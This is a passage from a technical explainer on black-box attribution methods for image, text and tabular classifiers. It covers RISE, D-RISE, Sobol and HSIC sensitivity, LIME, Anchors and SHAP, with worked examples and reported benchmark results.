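| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |

RISE also scored best on VGG16, but its deletion score was only slightly better than LIME's (0.098 against 0.101). The standard deviation over three runs of RISE was 0.0025, nearly as large as the difference.

In the pointing game, RISE was compared only with white-box methods. On the Pascal VOC photographs, it scored 87.3% with VGG16, while the best competitor scored 80.0%. With ResNet50 it scored 88.9% and lost to CAM, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, which scored 90.6%. On the harder COCO collection, RISE again won with VGG16, though narrowly, and lost with ResNet50.

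The comparison with LIME was uneven because RISE used 8,000 masks on ResNet50, while LIME used 1,000 samples, the setting in its published code. Petsiuk and colleagues attributed LIME's weaker maps to its superpixels, but the eightfold difference in runs could also have contributed, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. The comparison with Grad-CAM shows that a black-box method could compete on quality, though it required far more computation.

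Petsiuk and colleagues also published some failures, in which RISE found the important features but left patches of noise in the background of the map. They attributed the noise partly to the limited number of masks and said it occurs especially when an image contains objects of different sizes.

### Captions and object detectors

RISE needs only one number from each run, so it can explain any output that a user can reduce to a number. For a captioning program, this can be the probability of the next word given the image and the words so far. Petsiuk and colleagues made separate maps for "horse" and "carriage" in the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street." They also made one for "white", a word the program had not written. These maps were for a single image, presented as an illustration, and the researchers did not test them.

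Object detectors are harder to explain because they return many boxes, each with its own position and class probabilities. A mask can move a box, change its label or make it disappear. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, introduced D-RISE, which measures how well the detection survives each mask. It compares the original detection with every box that the detector proposes for the masked image, using the product

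similarity = box overlap × class similarity × objectness

Box overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Class similarity is the cosine between the two lists of class probabilities, and objectness is the detector's estimate of how likely the new box is to contain any object. The similarity is the product of these three factors, so values of 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5 give 0.36. A low value for any factor makes the product low, so a box in the right place with the wrong label has a low similarity. The highest similarity among the proposed boxes becomes the mask's weight, and the remaining steps are the same as in RISE.

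Most of the maps used 5,000 masks drawn on a finer 16-by-16 grid. Each image took about 70 seconds with the YOLOv3 detector and 170 seconds with Faster R-CNN, but one set of runs was enough to explain every detection in the image.

The user chooses which box to explain, and can choose one around an object the detector missed. In one photograph, the detector missed a backpack, but the map highlighted its straps. The network had apparently responded to them, and the failure probably came later in the process. Other maps showed detectors using evidence outside the box, such as ski poles when detecting skis and a tap when detecting a sink.

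To test whether D-RISE could find a known fault, Petsiuk and colleagues put a coloured dot at one corner of every box containing a fire hydrant or a stop sign and trained YOLOv3 on the altered images. In one image, after they moved the dot, the detector reported a hydrant where there was only background, and D-RISE's map highlighted the dot. This is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking map, because the researchers had planted the cause of the error. Randomising the detector's weights made the maps unintelligible, as it should.

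D-RISE also did better than Grad-CAM and plain gradients on deletion, insertion and the pointing game, but those two methods explained only the class probability, so they could not account for the position of the box. *On the Black-box Explainability of Object Detection Models* (2024) describes the same limitation in LIME and ordinary RISE when they are adapted to detectors. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) discusses D-RISE alongside several of its successors, including BODEM and D-CLOSE.

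### Learning more from each run

One way to reduce the number of runs is to choose the masks more evenly and analyse the outputs differently. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, borrowed a tool that engineers use to study physical models. Random masks make the model's output vary, and a *Sobol index* is the share of this variance that comes from a particular part. The *first-order* index counts only what the part contributes by itself. The *total* index adds every interaction in which the part takes part. For the dog, with masks that keep each part half of the time, the values are:

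| Part | RISE score | First-order Sobol index | Total Sobol index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Body | 0.675 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Tail | 0.675 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| Grass | 0.5625 | 0 | 0 |

The grass now gets 0. The gap between the two indices for the body shows that the body acts mainly in combination with other parts, but it doesn't identify those parts.

Estimating the indices for d parts takes N · (d + 2) runs, where N is the number of basic mask designs. Fel and colleagues used an 11-by-11 grid and 32 designs, which makes 3,936 runs, about half of RISE's 8,000. Their masks dim regions by varying amounts and come from a sequence that covers the possibilities more evenly than random draws. On four networks, the total index gave better (lower) deletion scores than RISE, for example 0.121 against 0.127 on ResNet50V2, where removing pixels in random order scored 0.235. On EfficientNet,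 however, RISE scored 0.119, hardly better than the 0.124 for random order.

The Sobol maps also converged faster. After 1,000 runs, the rank correlation between each method's map and its own 10,000-run map was 0.8 for Sobol and 0.65 for RISE. This measures how quickly the maps converge, not whether they are correct.

Variance doesn't show whether a part raises or lowers the model's score, so a part that lowers it can rank as high as one that raises it. Fel and colleagues offer a variant that takes its plus or minus sign from a single occlusion of the part. This shows the direction but brings back the earlier problem with redundant evidence. Occluding any one part of the dog photograph doesn't change the model's score, so the sign is zero and all four importance scores are zero.

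On film reviews, occluding one word at a time did better than the Sobol method, whose masks removed about half of the words and often took out the critical ones. When Fel and colleagues removed far fewer words, the two methods performed comparably. A mask density that suits photographs may therefore be wrong for text.

Novello, Fel and Vigouroux (2022), in *Making Sense of Dependence*, further reduced the number of model runs by using the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly the output depends on whether a patch is visible. For every pair of masked images, the program checks whether the masks both show or both hide the patch, and how close the two outputs are. If outputs tend to be closer when the patch is visible in both images or hidden in both, the patch matters. If visibility and output are independent, the exact HSIC value is zero. The same runs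 are used for every patch, so the number needed for a given accuracy does not grow with the number of patches, as it does for Sobol indices.

With 764 runs on a 7-by-7 grid, HSIC took about 1 second to explain a ResNet50 prediction, compared with 8.4 seconds for RISE. HSIC scored better on deletion (0.106 against 0.114, where lower is better) but worse on insertion (0.470 against 0.554, where higher is better). Novello and colleagues think this is because HSIC's maps are sharp, which helps deletion remove the evidence quickly, while RISE's are more spread out, so insertion restores useful secondary evidence earlier. Neither result alone settles which map is more faithful. RISE's insertion score here is also far from the 0.727 in the original paper, which shows that such scores are comparable only within one study.

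HSIC can also score pairs of patches. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the strongest single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2. Novello and colleagues chose which examples to show, and they say that not every image has significant interactions. On the object detector YOLOv4, HSIC took 34 seconds per image and D-RISE took 155. HSIC did better than D-RISE on insertion and worse on deletion, the reverse of its results on classifiers.

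### Finer masks and direct search

Smaller cells can show more detail but need more runs of the model. In *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, Sakowicz (2022) found that grids finer than about 12 by 12 gave noisy maps unless he used more than 10,000 masks. He replaced the squares with irregular polygons, which can follow an object's shape more closely. On ImageNet, this modestly improved deletion and insertion scores, but pointing game results improved only with large polygons. For vision transformers, Transformer Input Sampling removes tokens instead of pixels. This locates important patches better but requires control over how the model runs.

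RISE remains a common point of comparison. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses it with 4,000 masks as a control. If a white-box method designed for one type of network does no better than RISE, access to the network's internals has not made it more faithful. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) includes RISE in a benchmark of convolutional networks and transformers.

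The strongest recent results on insertion come from methods that search for good sets of regions instead of averaging over random ones. A greedy search starts with an empty image and repeatedly adds the region that raises the score most. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* compares several methods on photographs that the network ResNet-101 classified correctly. On insertion, RISE scored 0.622, HSIC 0.625, and greedy search 0.841, using about 4,100 runs. Greedy search also did better on deletion, scoring 0.130 against 0.248 for RISE. Part of its lead on insertion arises because it chooses each region to raise the same curve that insertion measures.

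The same work introduces TRACE, which looks for one small set of regions instead of ranking them all. In each of five rounds, it tries 32 random sets of a fixed size and makes the regions in the best seven more likely to be drawn in the next round. Starting the greedy search from TRACE's result raised the insertion score slightly, to 0.848. TRACE was also tested alone on 270 cases where a vision-language model had wrongly answered whether an object was in a picture. Showing the model only the chosen regions corrected the answer in 255 of them, after about 165 runs per image. The user has to fix the size of the set in advance, and the size affects which regions are chosen. The four best regions from an eight-region search matched only 43% of those from a four-region search.

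## LIME: fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME starts from the same data as RISE, a list of masks and the model's scores for the masked inputs. It fits a simple formula that predicts the scores from the masks, whereas RISE averages the scores. The formula is a *surrogate model*, a readable approximation of the black box near one input, and its coefficients are the explanation. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin applied LIME to a photograph of an acoustic guitar that a network had labelled "electric guitar". The fretboard accounted for much of the evidence for that label, which made the mistake understandable.

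### The algorithm

The surrogate's only input is the mask m. For d parts, it is

g(m) = w₀ + w₁m₁ + … + w_d m_d

where mᵢ is the mask's entry for part i, and the coefficient wᵢ is the amount that the part's presence adds to the predicted score. The program finds the coefficients as follows.

1. Draw N masks at random. In the original description, the program first picks how many parts to keep and then which ones.
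2. Build the altered input for each mask and run the model on it.
3. Give each altered input a weight that falls with its distance D from the original, π = exp(−D²/σ²). This function is the *proximity kernel*, and σ is its width.
4. Choose the coefficients that minimise the weighted squared error, Σ π · (v(m) − g(m))², using no more than K parts.

The limit K keeps the explanation short enough to read. Finding the best ten of 60 superpixels by trying every combination would take about 75 billion fits, so the program uses an approximation. It first runs Lasso, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero, and relaxes the penalty until K parts have nonzero coefficients. The penalty also shrinks those coefficients, so the program then refits them by ordinary least squares.

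LIME's general definition also allows other surrogates, such as a decision tree of limited depth, but Ribeiro and colleagues tested only linear ones. On a laptop in 2016, LIME took under three seconds to draw 5,000 samples and explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees. Explaining an image classification from Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

The published software differs from this description. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) explain in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* that the default image version keeps each superpixel with probability one half and fills each removed one with its own average colour. It makes 1,000 altered copies and uses ridge regression, which shrinks the coefficients slightly but keeps them all. The user usually sees the five superpixels with the highest positive coefficients.

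### What "local" means

LIME makes its samples by removing whole parts of the input, so no sample shows the dog's head slightly darker or turned to one side. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual distance D between a mask and the intact input as the square root of the number of missing parts, so D² is the number of missing parts. A sample is therefore near the original if few parts are missing.

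Randomly masked copies are also rarely close to the original image. The photographs that Garreau and Mardaoui used had about 60 superpixels on average. If the program keeps each with probability one half, a typical copy lacks 30, and the nearest of 1,000 copies usually still lacks about 18. Under the default image kernel, which uses a different distance, a copy that lacks half of its superpixels gets about half the weight of the intact image. The fitted line therefore mostly describes how the model responds to heavily damaged images, for which missingness bias can be severe.

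For tables, LIME divides each numeric column into four ranges, or bins, that contain equal numbers of training rows. It counts a column as "present" when the sampled value falls in the same bin as the original. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) note in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the program picks bins uniformly and separately for each column. The samples therefore spread over the whole range of the training data and ignore correlations between columns. Two patients whose values fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model gives them different predictions.

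### Fitting a line to the dog

In the example of the dog on the lawn, the program uses all sixteen masks, does not limit the number of parts, and first weights every mask equally. The table also shows two narrower kernels, where D² is the number of missing parts.

| Kernel | Head | Body | Tail | Grass | Line's prediction for the full image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.675 | 0.225 | 0.225 | 0 | 1.125 |
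| σ = 1 | 0.419 | 0.177 | 0.177 | 0 | 0.995 |
| σ = 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0 | 0.901 |

The classifier gives the full image a score of 0.9, but with equal weights the line predicts 1.125, which is not a possible probability. The line adds the head's contribution to that of the body and tail, although the classifier needs only one of the two. When the head is missing but the body and tail are visible, the line predicts 0.45 and the classifier gives 0.9. Overall, the line accounts for 73% of the variance in the classifier's scores.

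With equal weights, each coefficient is the mean score when the part is present minus the mean score when it is missing. This is twice the difference between the part's RISE score and the mean over all masks, so LIME and RISE rank the dog's parts in the same order. However, LIME gives the grass 0, where RISE gave it 0.5625. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) lists this difference of means in its table of formulas as the Banzhaf value, another quantity from game theory. Covert and colleagues showed that other kernels make LIME's coefficients equal to other known attributions, including the Shapley values used in SHAP.

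A narrower kernel makes the line more accurate at the photograph but shrinks the coefficients. At σ = 0.5, a copy with one part missing has a weight of about 0.018 and a copy with two missing about 0.0003. The fit then depends almost entirely on the intact image and the copies that lack one part, which all score 0.9. As σ approaches zero, every coefficient approaches 0, the same score that occlusion gave, so a narrow kernel brings back the problem of redundant evidence.

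*s-LIME* (2022) calls this "the paradox of small bandwidth". In its example, which uses a dataset of wines, LIME gave every column a coefficient of zero at a kernel width of 0.1. The surrogate never accounted for more than 60% of the variation in the model's output around the inputs. Explanations are less sensitive to changes in width when the kernel is already very wide. In experiments with linear text models, *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) reports that the explanations changed little as the width increased further.

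The limit K can also mislead users. The body and tail have equal coefficients, so an explanation with K = 2 would contain the head and only one of them, depending on sampling noise. A user who saw the head and body might conclude that the tail doesn't matter, though neither the body nor the tail affects the score without the other.

### Two limits that the inventors gave

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that some behaviour cannot be explained using these parts. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", removing superpixels cannot reveal the reason, because the tone is a property of the whole image. More samples would not help. The user would have to choose a different kind of part, such as colour tone, and would only know to choose it if they already suspected the cause.

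They also warned that a linear surrogate may fit badly even near the input. They suggested measuring the fit on the sampled data and showing the result to the user, or using it to choose between kinds of surrogate. For the dog, a decision tree could reproduce all sixteen scores by checking whether the head is visible and, if not, whether the body and tail both are. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) proposes a tree-based surrogate because the surrogate has to be simple enough to read but flexible enough to approximate the model. A tree with dozens of branches would be hard to read.

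Knab and colleagues sort the many later variants of LIME by the problem they address: poor locality, poor fit, explanations that are hard to read, variation between runs, and long computing time. They warn that fixing one problem can worsen another, since sampling more closely around the input may take longer.

### What the coefficients converge to

LIME can also be tested on models so simple that the right answer is known. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the image version's coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, and derived a formula for them. Their guarantee requires a number of samples proportional to d⁷ · e^(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width. At the default width of 0.25, the exponential factor alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. This is a worst-case bound, so far fewer samples may be enough, but the proof doesn't show that 1,000 are.

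One test model detects a fixed shape, giving 1 if every pixel of the shape is bright and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside one superpixel, LIME correctly gives that superpixel a coefficient of 1 and the others 0. If the shape is spread over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each gets about 1/2^(p−1), even if one of them contains only a few of the shape's pixels. With four superpixels, each coefficient is about 0.125. Hiding any one of the four changes the output from 1 to 0, so occlusion would give each a score of 1. LIME handles alternative parts, any one of which is enough for the model, better than occlusion does, but it understates the importance of parts that the model needs together.

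If the model being explained is linear, LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is the model's coefficient for each pixel times the difference between that pixel and its replacement, summed over the superpixel. A superpixel that matches its replacement therefore gets a coefficient of 0, however much weight the model gives to that area. By default, the program replaces each superpixel with its own average colour, so "removing" a patch of uniform colour, such as clear sky, has almost no effect.

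This formula also connects LIME with integrated gradients, a white-box method that averages the gradient along a path from the replacement image to the original. Garreau and Mardaoui summed the integrated gradients within each superpixel and compared the top five superpixels with LIME's. The overlap, measured as the number of superpixels on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.99 for a tiny network and 0.35 for InceptionV3. Random choice would give about 0.05. Integrated gradients took 20 model queries instead of 1,000. Unlike LIME, the method fails on a random forest, because the forest's gradient is zero almost everywhere.

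On tabular data, LIME's settings can give a coefficient of zero to a column that the model uses. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed a simplified version of LIME on the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, which does not use the other eight columns. At a kernel width of 1, the first two coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1, and the rest were close to zero. LIME had identified the right columns but gave their equal and opposite effects coefficients of very different sizes. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero but the first was not.

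Their later analysis of the default software corrects this picture. For a linear model, the kernel width turns out to have no effect on the coefficients, but the number of bins does. If the model multiplies column j by λ, the coefficient becomes

λ × (mean of the input's own bin − average of the other bins' means)

Suppose a column's values are spread evenly from −10 to 10, and the input has the value 1. With four bins, the input's bin has a mean of 2.5, the others average about −0.83, and the coefficient is about 3.3λ. With five bins, the input falls in the middle one, whose mean is 0. The others also average 0, so the coefficient is 0, however large λ is. Garreau and von Luxburg confirmed the effect in an experiment with ten such columns, where changing from four bins to five brought all the coefficients close to zero.

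The zero means that a middling value neither raises nor lowers the output compared with the average of the other bins, and a user would be wrong to conclude from it that the model ignores this column.

For non-linear models, the kernel width matters and can even change a coefficient's sign. In a model of wine data, one column counted in favour of the prediction at some widths and against it at others. Garreau and von Luxburg recommend wide kernels and consider the default, which grows with the square root of the number of columns, satisfactory. They also found that columns the model does not use get a coefficient of zero, up to sampling noise, and that a small change in the model's outputs changes the coefficients only a little.

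### The original experiments

Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models they could read directly. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME, with K = 10 and 15,000 samples, found over 90% of the words the models used. Removing words one at a time did much worse on the trees, where a single removal often had no effect. The test measured recall, so it did not penalise LIME for also listing words the model ignored.

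Next, they asked crowd workers to choose between two classifiers that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". The first was trained on the raw posts and relied on irrelevant words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them in the atheism group. For the second, the researchers had removed many such words from the training data.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on new web pages about religion |
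|---|---|---|
| Trained on raw posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone relying on held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. The workers knew something about religion but were not machine-learning experts. They saw six-word explanations of six documents and were good at picking the better classifier. They did best when the program chose documents whose explanations together covered many important words without repetition. Explanations made by removing words one at a time also worked, though less well, so LIME accounts for only part of the workers' success.

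In another experiment, workers read LIME's explanations and marked words that the worse classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words and gave it to new workers for the next round. Each worker took 3.6 minutes on average, so three rounds on one classifier took just under 11 minutes of work in total. The final classifiers did much better on the new web pages, which the workers had never seen.

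The best-known experiment used a deliberately bad classifier of wolves and huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf was on snow and no husky was, so it learned to recognise the snow. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
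|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The students learned something from the heatmaps. However, the experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs a second time without the heatmaps, and superpixels can show this kind of fault well. The result supports using LIME to find a visible, localised flaw, but the experiment did not test how often LIME would reveal a subtler one.

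### Anchors

A list of weights does not show which other inputs it applies to. A user who sees that "not" counted as positive in "This movie is not bad" may wrongly expect it to count as positive in a sentence containing "not good". In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) called this problem unclear coverage and replaced the weights with an if-then rule. For "This movie is not bad", the rule is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model predicts "positive".

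A rule A is an *anchor* if the prediction almost always stays the same when the rule's conditions hold and everything else varies:

precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x) | A holds for z) ≥ τ

Here f gives the predicted label, z is a randomly altered copy of the input x, and τ is a threshold, set to 0.95 in the experiments. The *coverage* of a rule is the share of altered copies to which it applies. In a restaurant review from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), four words formed an anchor with precision 0.97 and coverage 0.12.

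The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the ten most precise candidates in each round and runs the model more often when it is unclear which candidates are best. It returns the rule with the widest coverage among those that reach the threshold with high confidence. An earlier version, in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), looked for the shortest precise rule instead.

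For the dog, suppose that a score of 0.9 counts as the prediction "dog" and that altered copies keep each remaining part half of the time. "Head visible" and "body and tail visible" both have a precision of 1, but the first has a coverage of 0.5 and the second only 0.25, so the search would return the head. This is a sufficient condition, and unlike LIME's weights it doesn't mix the two routes to the prediction, but the user would not learn that the second route exists.

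For a model predicting whether released prisoners would be rearrested, one anchor was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions. For a question-answering system given a photograph with a dog in it, the anchor was the single word "What", so the system answered "dog" even when asked "What floor is featured in this picture?"

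They also tested whether 26 students could predict a model's behaviour on new inputs after seeing one or two explanations. The students could answer "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of attempted questions that were answered correctly, followed by the percentage of questions attempted.

| Task | With LIME | With anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 68.3 correct, 89.2 attempted | 100 correct, 43.1 attempted |
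| Income, two explanations | 89.9 correct, 78.5 attempted | 87.4 correct, 62.3 attempted |
| Rearrest, one explanation | 98.1 correct, 55.4 attempted | 97.8 correct, 24.6 attempted |
| Rearrest, two explanations | 72.9 correct, 63.1 attempted | 95.8 correct, 45.4 attempted |
| Questions about a first picture | 57.5 correct, 71.5 attempted | 93.0 correct, 31.9 attempted |
| Questions about a second picture | 76.3 correct, 54.2 attempted | 98.9 correct, 27.3 attempted |

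Anchors mostly prevented confident mistakes, because students could see when a rule did not apply, but students also left more questions unanswered. On the income task with one explanation, students using LIME answered roughly 61% of all the questions correctly and about 28% incorrectly, while those using anchors answered about 43% correctly and none incorrectly. Which method is better depends on how harmful a mistake would be. Students also answered faster with anchors on every task, and 21 of the 26 preferred them.

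Anchors work badly near a decision boundary, where almost any change to the input alters the prediction. In one example, a model gave a person a 57% chance of a high income, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine conditions, so it applied to hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that LIME's weights may be more informative in such cases.

Two anchors with different predictions can also apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues thought this unlikely, given the high precision required. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) reports a repeat of their experiments on three tabular datasets, which found such conflicts for every dataset and model. The conflicts were often most common for logistic regression and least common for random forests. The precision guarantee covers altered copies of one input, and anchors for different inputs come from separate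 searches, so the method doesn't force them to agree.

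## SHAP: sharing out the output with Shapley values

LIME's line, fitted with equal weights, overshot the classifier's score of 0.9 for the dog on the lawn. SHAP divides the 0.9 among the parts of the photograph, so the shares add up to it exactly. It uses the *Shapley value*, a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 to split a group's earnings fairly among its members. In SHAP, the members are the parts of an input and the earnings are the model's output. Štrumbelj and Kononenko had used Shapley values to explain classifiers by 2010, and Lundberg and Lee connected the idea to LIME in 2017.

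### Averaging over orders

Suppose the parts of the photograph appear one at a time, and each part gets credit for the change in the score when it appears. This credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value of a part is its average credit over all possible orders. The grass never changes the score, so its Shapley value is 0. The other three parts can appear in six orders.

| Order of appearance | Head | Body | Tail |
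|---|---|---|---|
| Head, body, tail | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Head, tail, body | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Body, head, tail | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Body, tail, head | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Tail, head, body | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Tail, body, head | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The same average can be written with sets instead of orders. For part i among d parts, it is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

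The sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of parts in S. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S appear before i. When i is the head, this share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 each for the body alone and the tail alone, and 1/3 for the body and tail together. The head adds 0.9 unless the body and tail are both there already, so its Shapley value is (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6) × 0.9 = 0.6.

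These weights give every set size the same total influence. With equal weights, LIME's coefficients are Banzhaf values, which give each individual set the same influence. The difference grows with the number of parts. Nearly all subsets of 49 patches contain roughly half of the patches, so a Banzhaf value mostly describes half-masked images. A Shapley value depends just as much on images that are almost empty or almost complete as on half-masked ones.

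The dog's values add up to 0.9 because the classifier gives an empty picture a score of 0. In general, Shapley values add up to f(x) − v(∅), where f(x) is the score for the full input and v(∅) is the score with every part removed. If a credit model predicts a 35% risk of default for one applicant and 10% on average, SHAP divides the difference of 25 percentage points among the applicant's features.

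### Three properties and a theorem

Lundberg and Lee justified Shapley values by listing three properties that an attribution should have.

- *Local accuracy*: the attributions and v(∅) add up to f(x).
- *Missingness*: a part that the original input already lacks gets 0, such as a word that does not occur in the sentence.
- *Consistency*: if the model changes so that a part adds at least as much as before to every set of other parts, the part's attribution does not fall.

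Every method Lundberg and Lee examined already had missingness, so only the other two properties can distinguish between them. Occlusion, for example, gives the dog's parts scores of zero, which do not add up to 0.9. An attribution is additive if it explains the output as a constant plus one number for each part that is present. Lundberg and Lee built on a 1985 result by Young to prove that, for any given way of removing parts, Shapley values are the only additive attribution with all three properties.

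The theorem takes v(S) as given, so two users who fill in the missing features differently will get different Shapley values, each set unique for its own v. The theorem also covers only additive explanations, so it doesn't justify preferring Shapley values to a non-additive rule such as "the head is visible". It also doesn't show that someone debugging a model needs these three properties more than other properties.

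Lundberg and Lee also compared the methods with people's judgements. In one task, a sickness score was 5 if a patient had only a fever or only a cough, 2 if the patient had both, and 0 otherwise. Thirty people divided the score of 2 between the symptoms. In another task, 52 people divided a $5 profit among three men who had answered five, four and no questions correctly. The profit depended only on the best individual result. Shapley values give each symptom 1, and give the men $3, $2 and $0. People's most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. Both tasks asked people to assign credit, which is the problem Shapley values were designed for, so the agreement is stronger evidence that people find SHAP's division fair than that they can use the numbers to understand a model.

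### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee looked for a kernel, or weighting of the masks, that would turn LIME's coefficients into Shapley values, and found

π(S) = (d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The resulting method, *KernelSHAP*, drops LIME's penalty on large coefficients and its limit on the number of parts. The kernel is infinite for the empty set and the full set, which means that the line has to match the model exactly at both.

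For the dog's head, body and tail, the remaining six sets all have the same weight, 1/3. The body and tail are interchangeable, so they have the same coefficient, b. The three coefficients must add up to 0.9, so the head's coefficient is 0.9 − 2b.

| Parts kept | v(S) | Line's prediction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.9 | 0.9 − 2b | 4b² |
| Body | 0 | b | b² |
| Tail | 0 | b | b² |
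| Head and body | 0.9 | 0.9 − b | b² |
| Head and tail | 0.9 | 0.9 − b | b² |
| Body and tail | 0.9 | 2b | (0.9 − 2b)² |

The errors add up to 12b² − 3.6b + 0.81. The sum is smallest where its slope, 24b − 3.6, is zero, so b = 0.15 and the head gets 0.6, which are the Shapley values.

The result holds for any v. Setting the slope of the weighted error to zero for each coefficient, while keeping their total fixed, gives one equation per part. With this kernel, the other parts' coefficients enter every equation in the same way and merge into a constant:

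φᵢ = constant + [d/(d − 1)] · Σ π(S) · v(S)

The sum runs over the sets that contain i, except the full set. The constant is the same for every part, so it cancels when we subtract one part's equation from another's. This shows that any two coefficients differ by the same amount as the corresponding Shapley values. The coefficients also have the same total as the Shapley values, so the two must be equal. For the dog, the second term is 1.35 for the head and 0.9 each for the body and tail. Subtracting 0.75 from each brings the total to 0.9 and gives 0.6 for the head and 0.15 each for the body and tail.

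The line still fits the classifier badly. It predicts 0.3 for the body and tail together, but the classifier gives 0.9. A poor fit in KernelSHAP therefore means that adding up single effects describes the model poorly, not that the Shapley values are wrong.

KernelSHAP's kernel is symmetric, unlike LIME's. With 49 patches, an image with one patch visible and an image with one patch missing each have a weight of 1/49, while a half-masked image has a weight of about 10⁻¹⁵. The explanation therefore depends heavily on the model's behaviour on nearly empty images, which are about as unlike its training data as any image the method can produce.

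### Estimating the values with fewer runs

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires the model's score on all 2^d sets of parts, which is over a million sets for 20 parts and over a billion for 30. TreeSHAP and Deep SHAP avoid this by using the structure of decision trees and neural networks, but a user with only query access has to estimate the values from a sample of the sets.

Permutation sampling estimates Shapley values directly from their definition. The program shuffles the parts, adds them one at a time, records how much each one changes the score, and averages each part's changes over many shuffles. For the dog, 100 shuffles would typically leave an error of about 0.04 in the head's value of 0.6. Halving that error would take 400 shuffles.

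KernelSHAP instead fits its line to a sample of sets, so every run helps to estimate every part's value. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, it needed fewer runs than earlier sampling methods to reach similar accuracy. The software improves KernelSHAP with *paired sampling*. Whenever it runs the model on a set of parts, it also runs the model on the complement, the set of all the other parts.

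In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) introduced Leverage SHAP, which changes how KernelSHAP chooses the sets. KernelSHAP mostly draws very small and very large sets. Leverage SHAP picks a size, with every size equally likely, and then a random set of that size. Musco and Witter proved that the number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows only in proportion to d · log d, although the error also depends on how well a linear function can fit v.

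They tested the methods on eight datasets, with tree models for which TreeSHAP can compute the exact values. The table gives the mean squared error relative to the size of the true values on four of the datasets, with ten runs per feature.

| Dataset | Plain KernelSHAP | KernelSHAP in the SHAP library | Leverage SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 0.030 | 0.0030 | 0.0002 |
| Adult | 0.060 | 0.0104 | 0.0042 |
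| NHANES | 0.054 | 0.0071 | 0.0051 |
| Communities | 0.118 | 0.0231 | 0.0139 |

Across all the datasets, Leverage SHAP roughly halved the squared error of the library's version. The practical difference is smaller because the errors are squared. On Communities, the typical error falls from about 15% of the size of the values to about 12%, compared with 34% for the plain method. Paired sampling alone reduced the squared error by a factor of about four or more.

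In *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) explain why pairing helps so much. Shapley values depend only on the difference between each set's score and its complement's score. In the dog's case, the head alone scores 0.9, and so do the body and tail together. A model that scored both at 0.2 would have the same Shapley values. Running the model on both sets of a pair separates the difference between their scores from the average, which only adds noise.

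*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) also improves the estimates, by combining regression and sampling. The method first fits a simple model to v, such as a set of decision trees, and computes that model's Shapley values exactly. It then estimates the Shapley values of the remaining error by sampling, and adds the two results. The better the simple model fits, the smaller the remaining error. The error in the final estimates was up to 11 times lower than with permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than with KernelSHAP and 3.4 times lower than with Leverage SHAP. But with few runs, the version based on trees did worse than KernelSHAP, because the trees had too little data to learn from.

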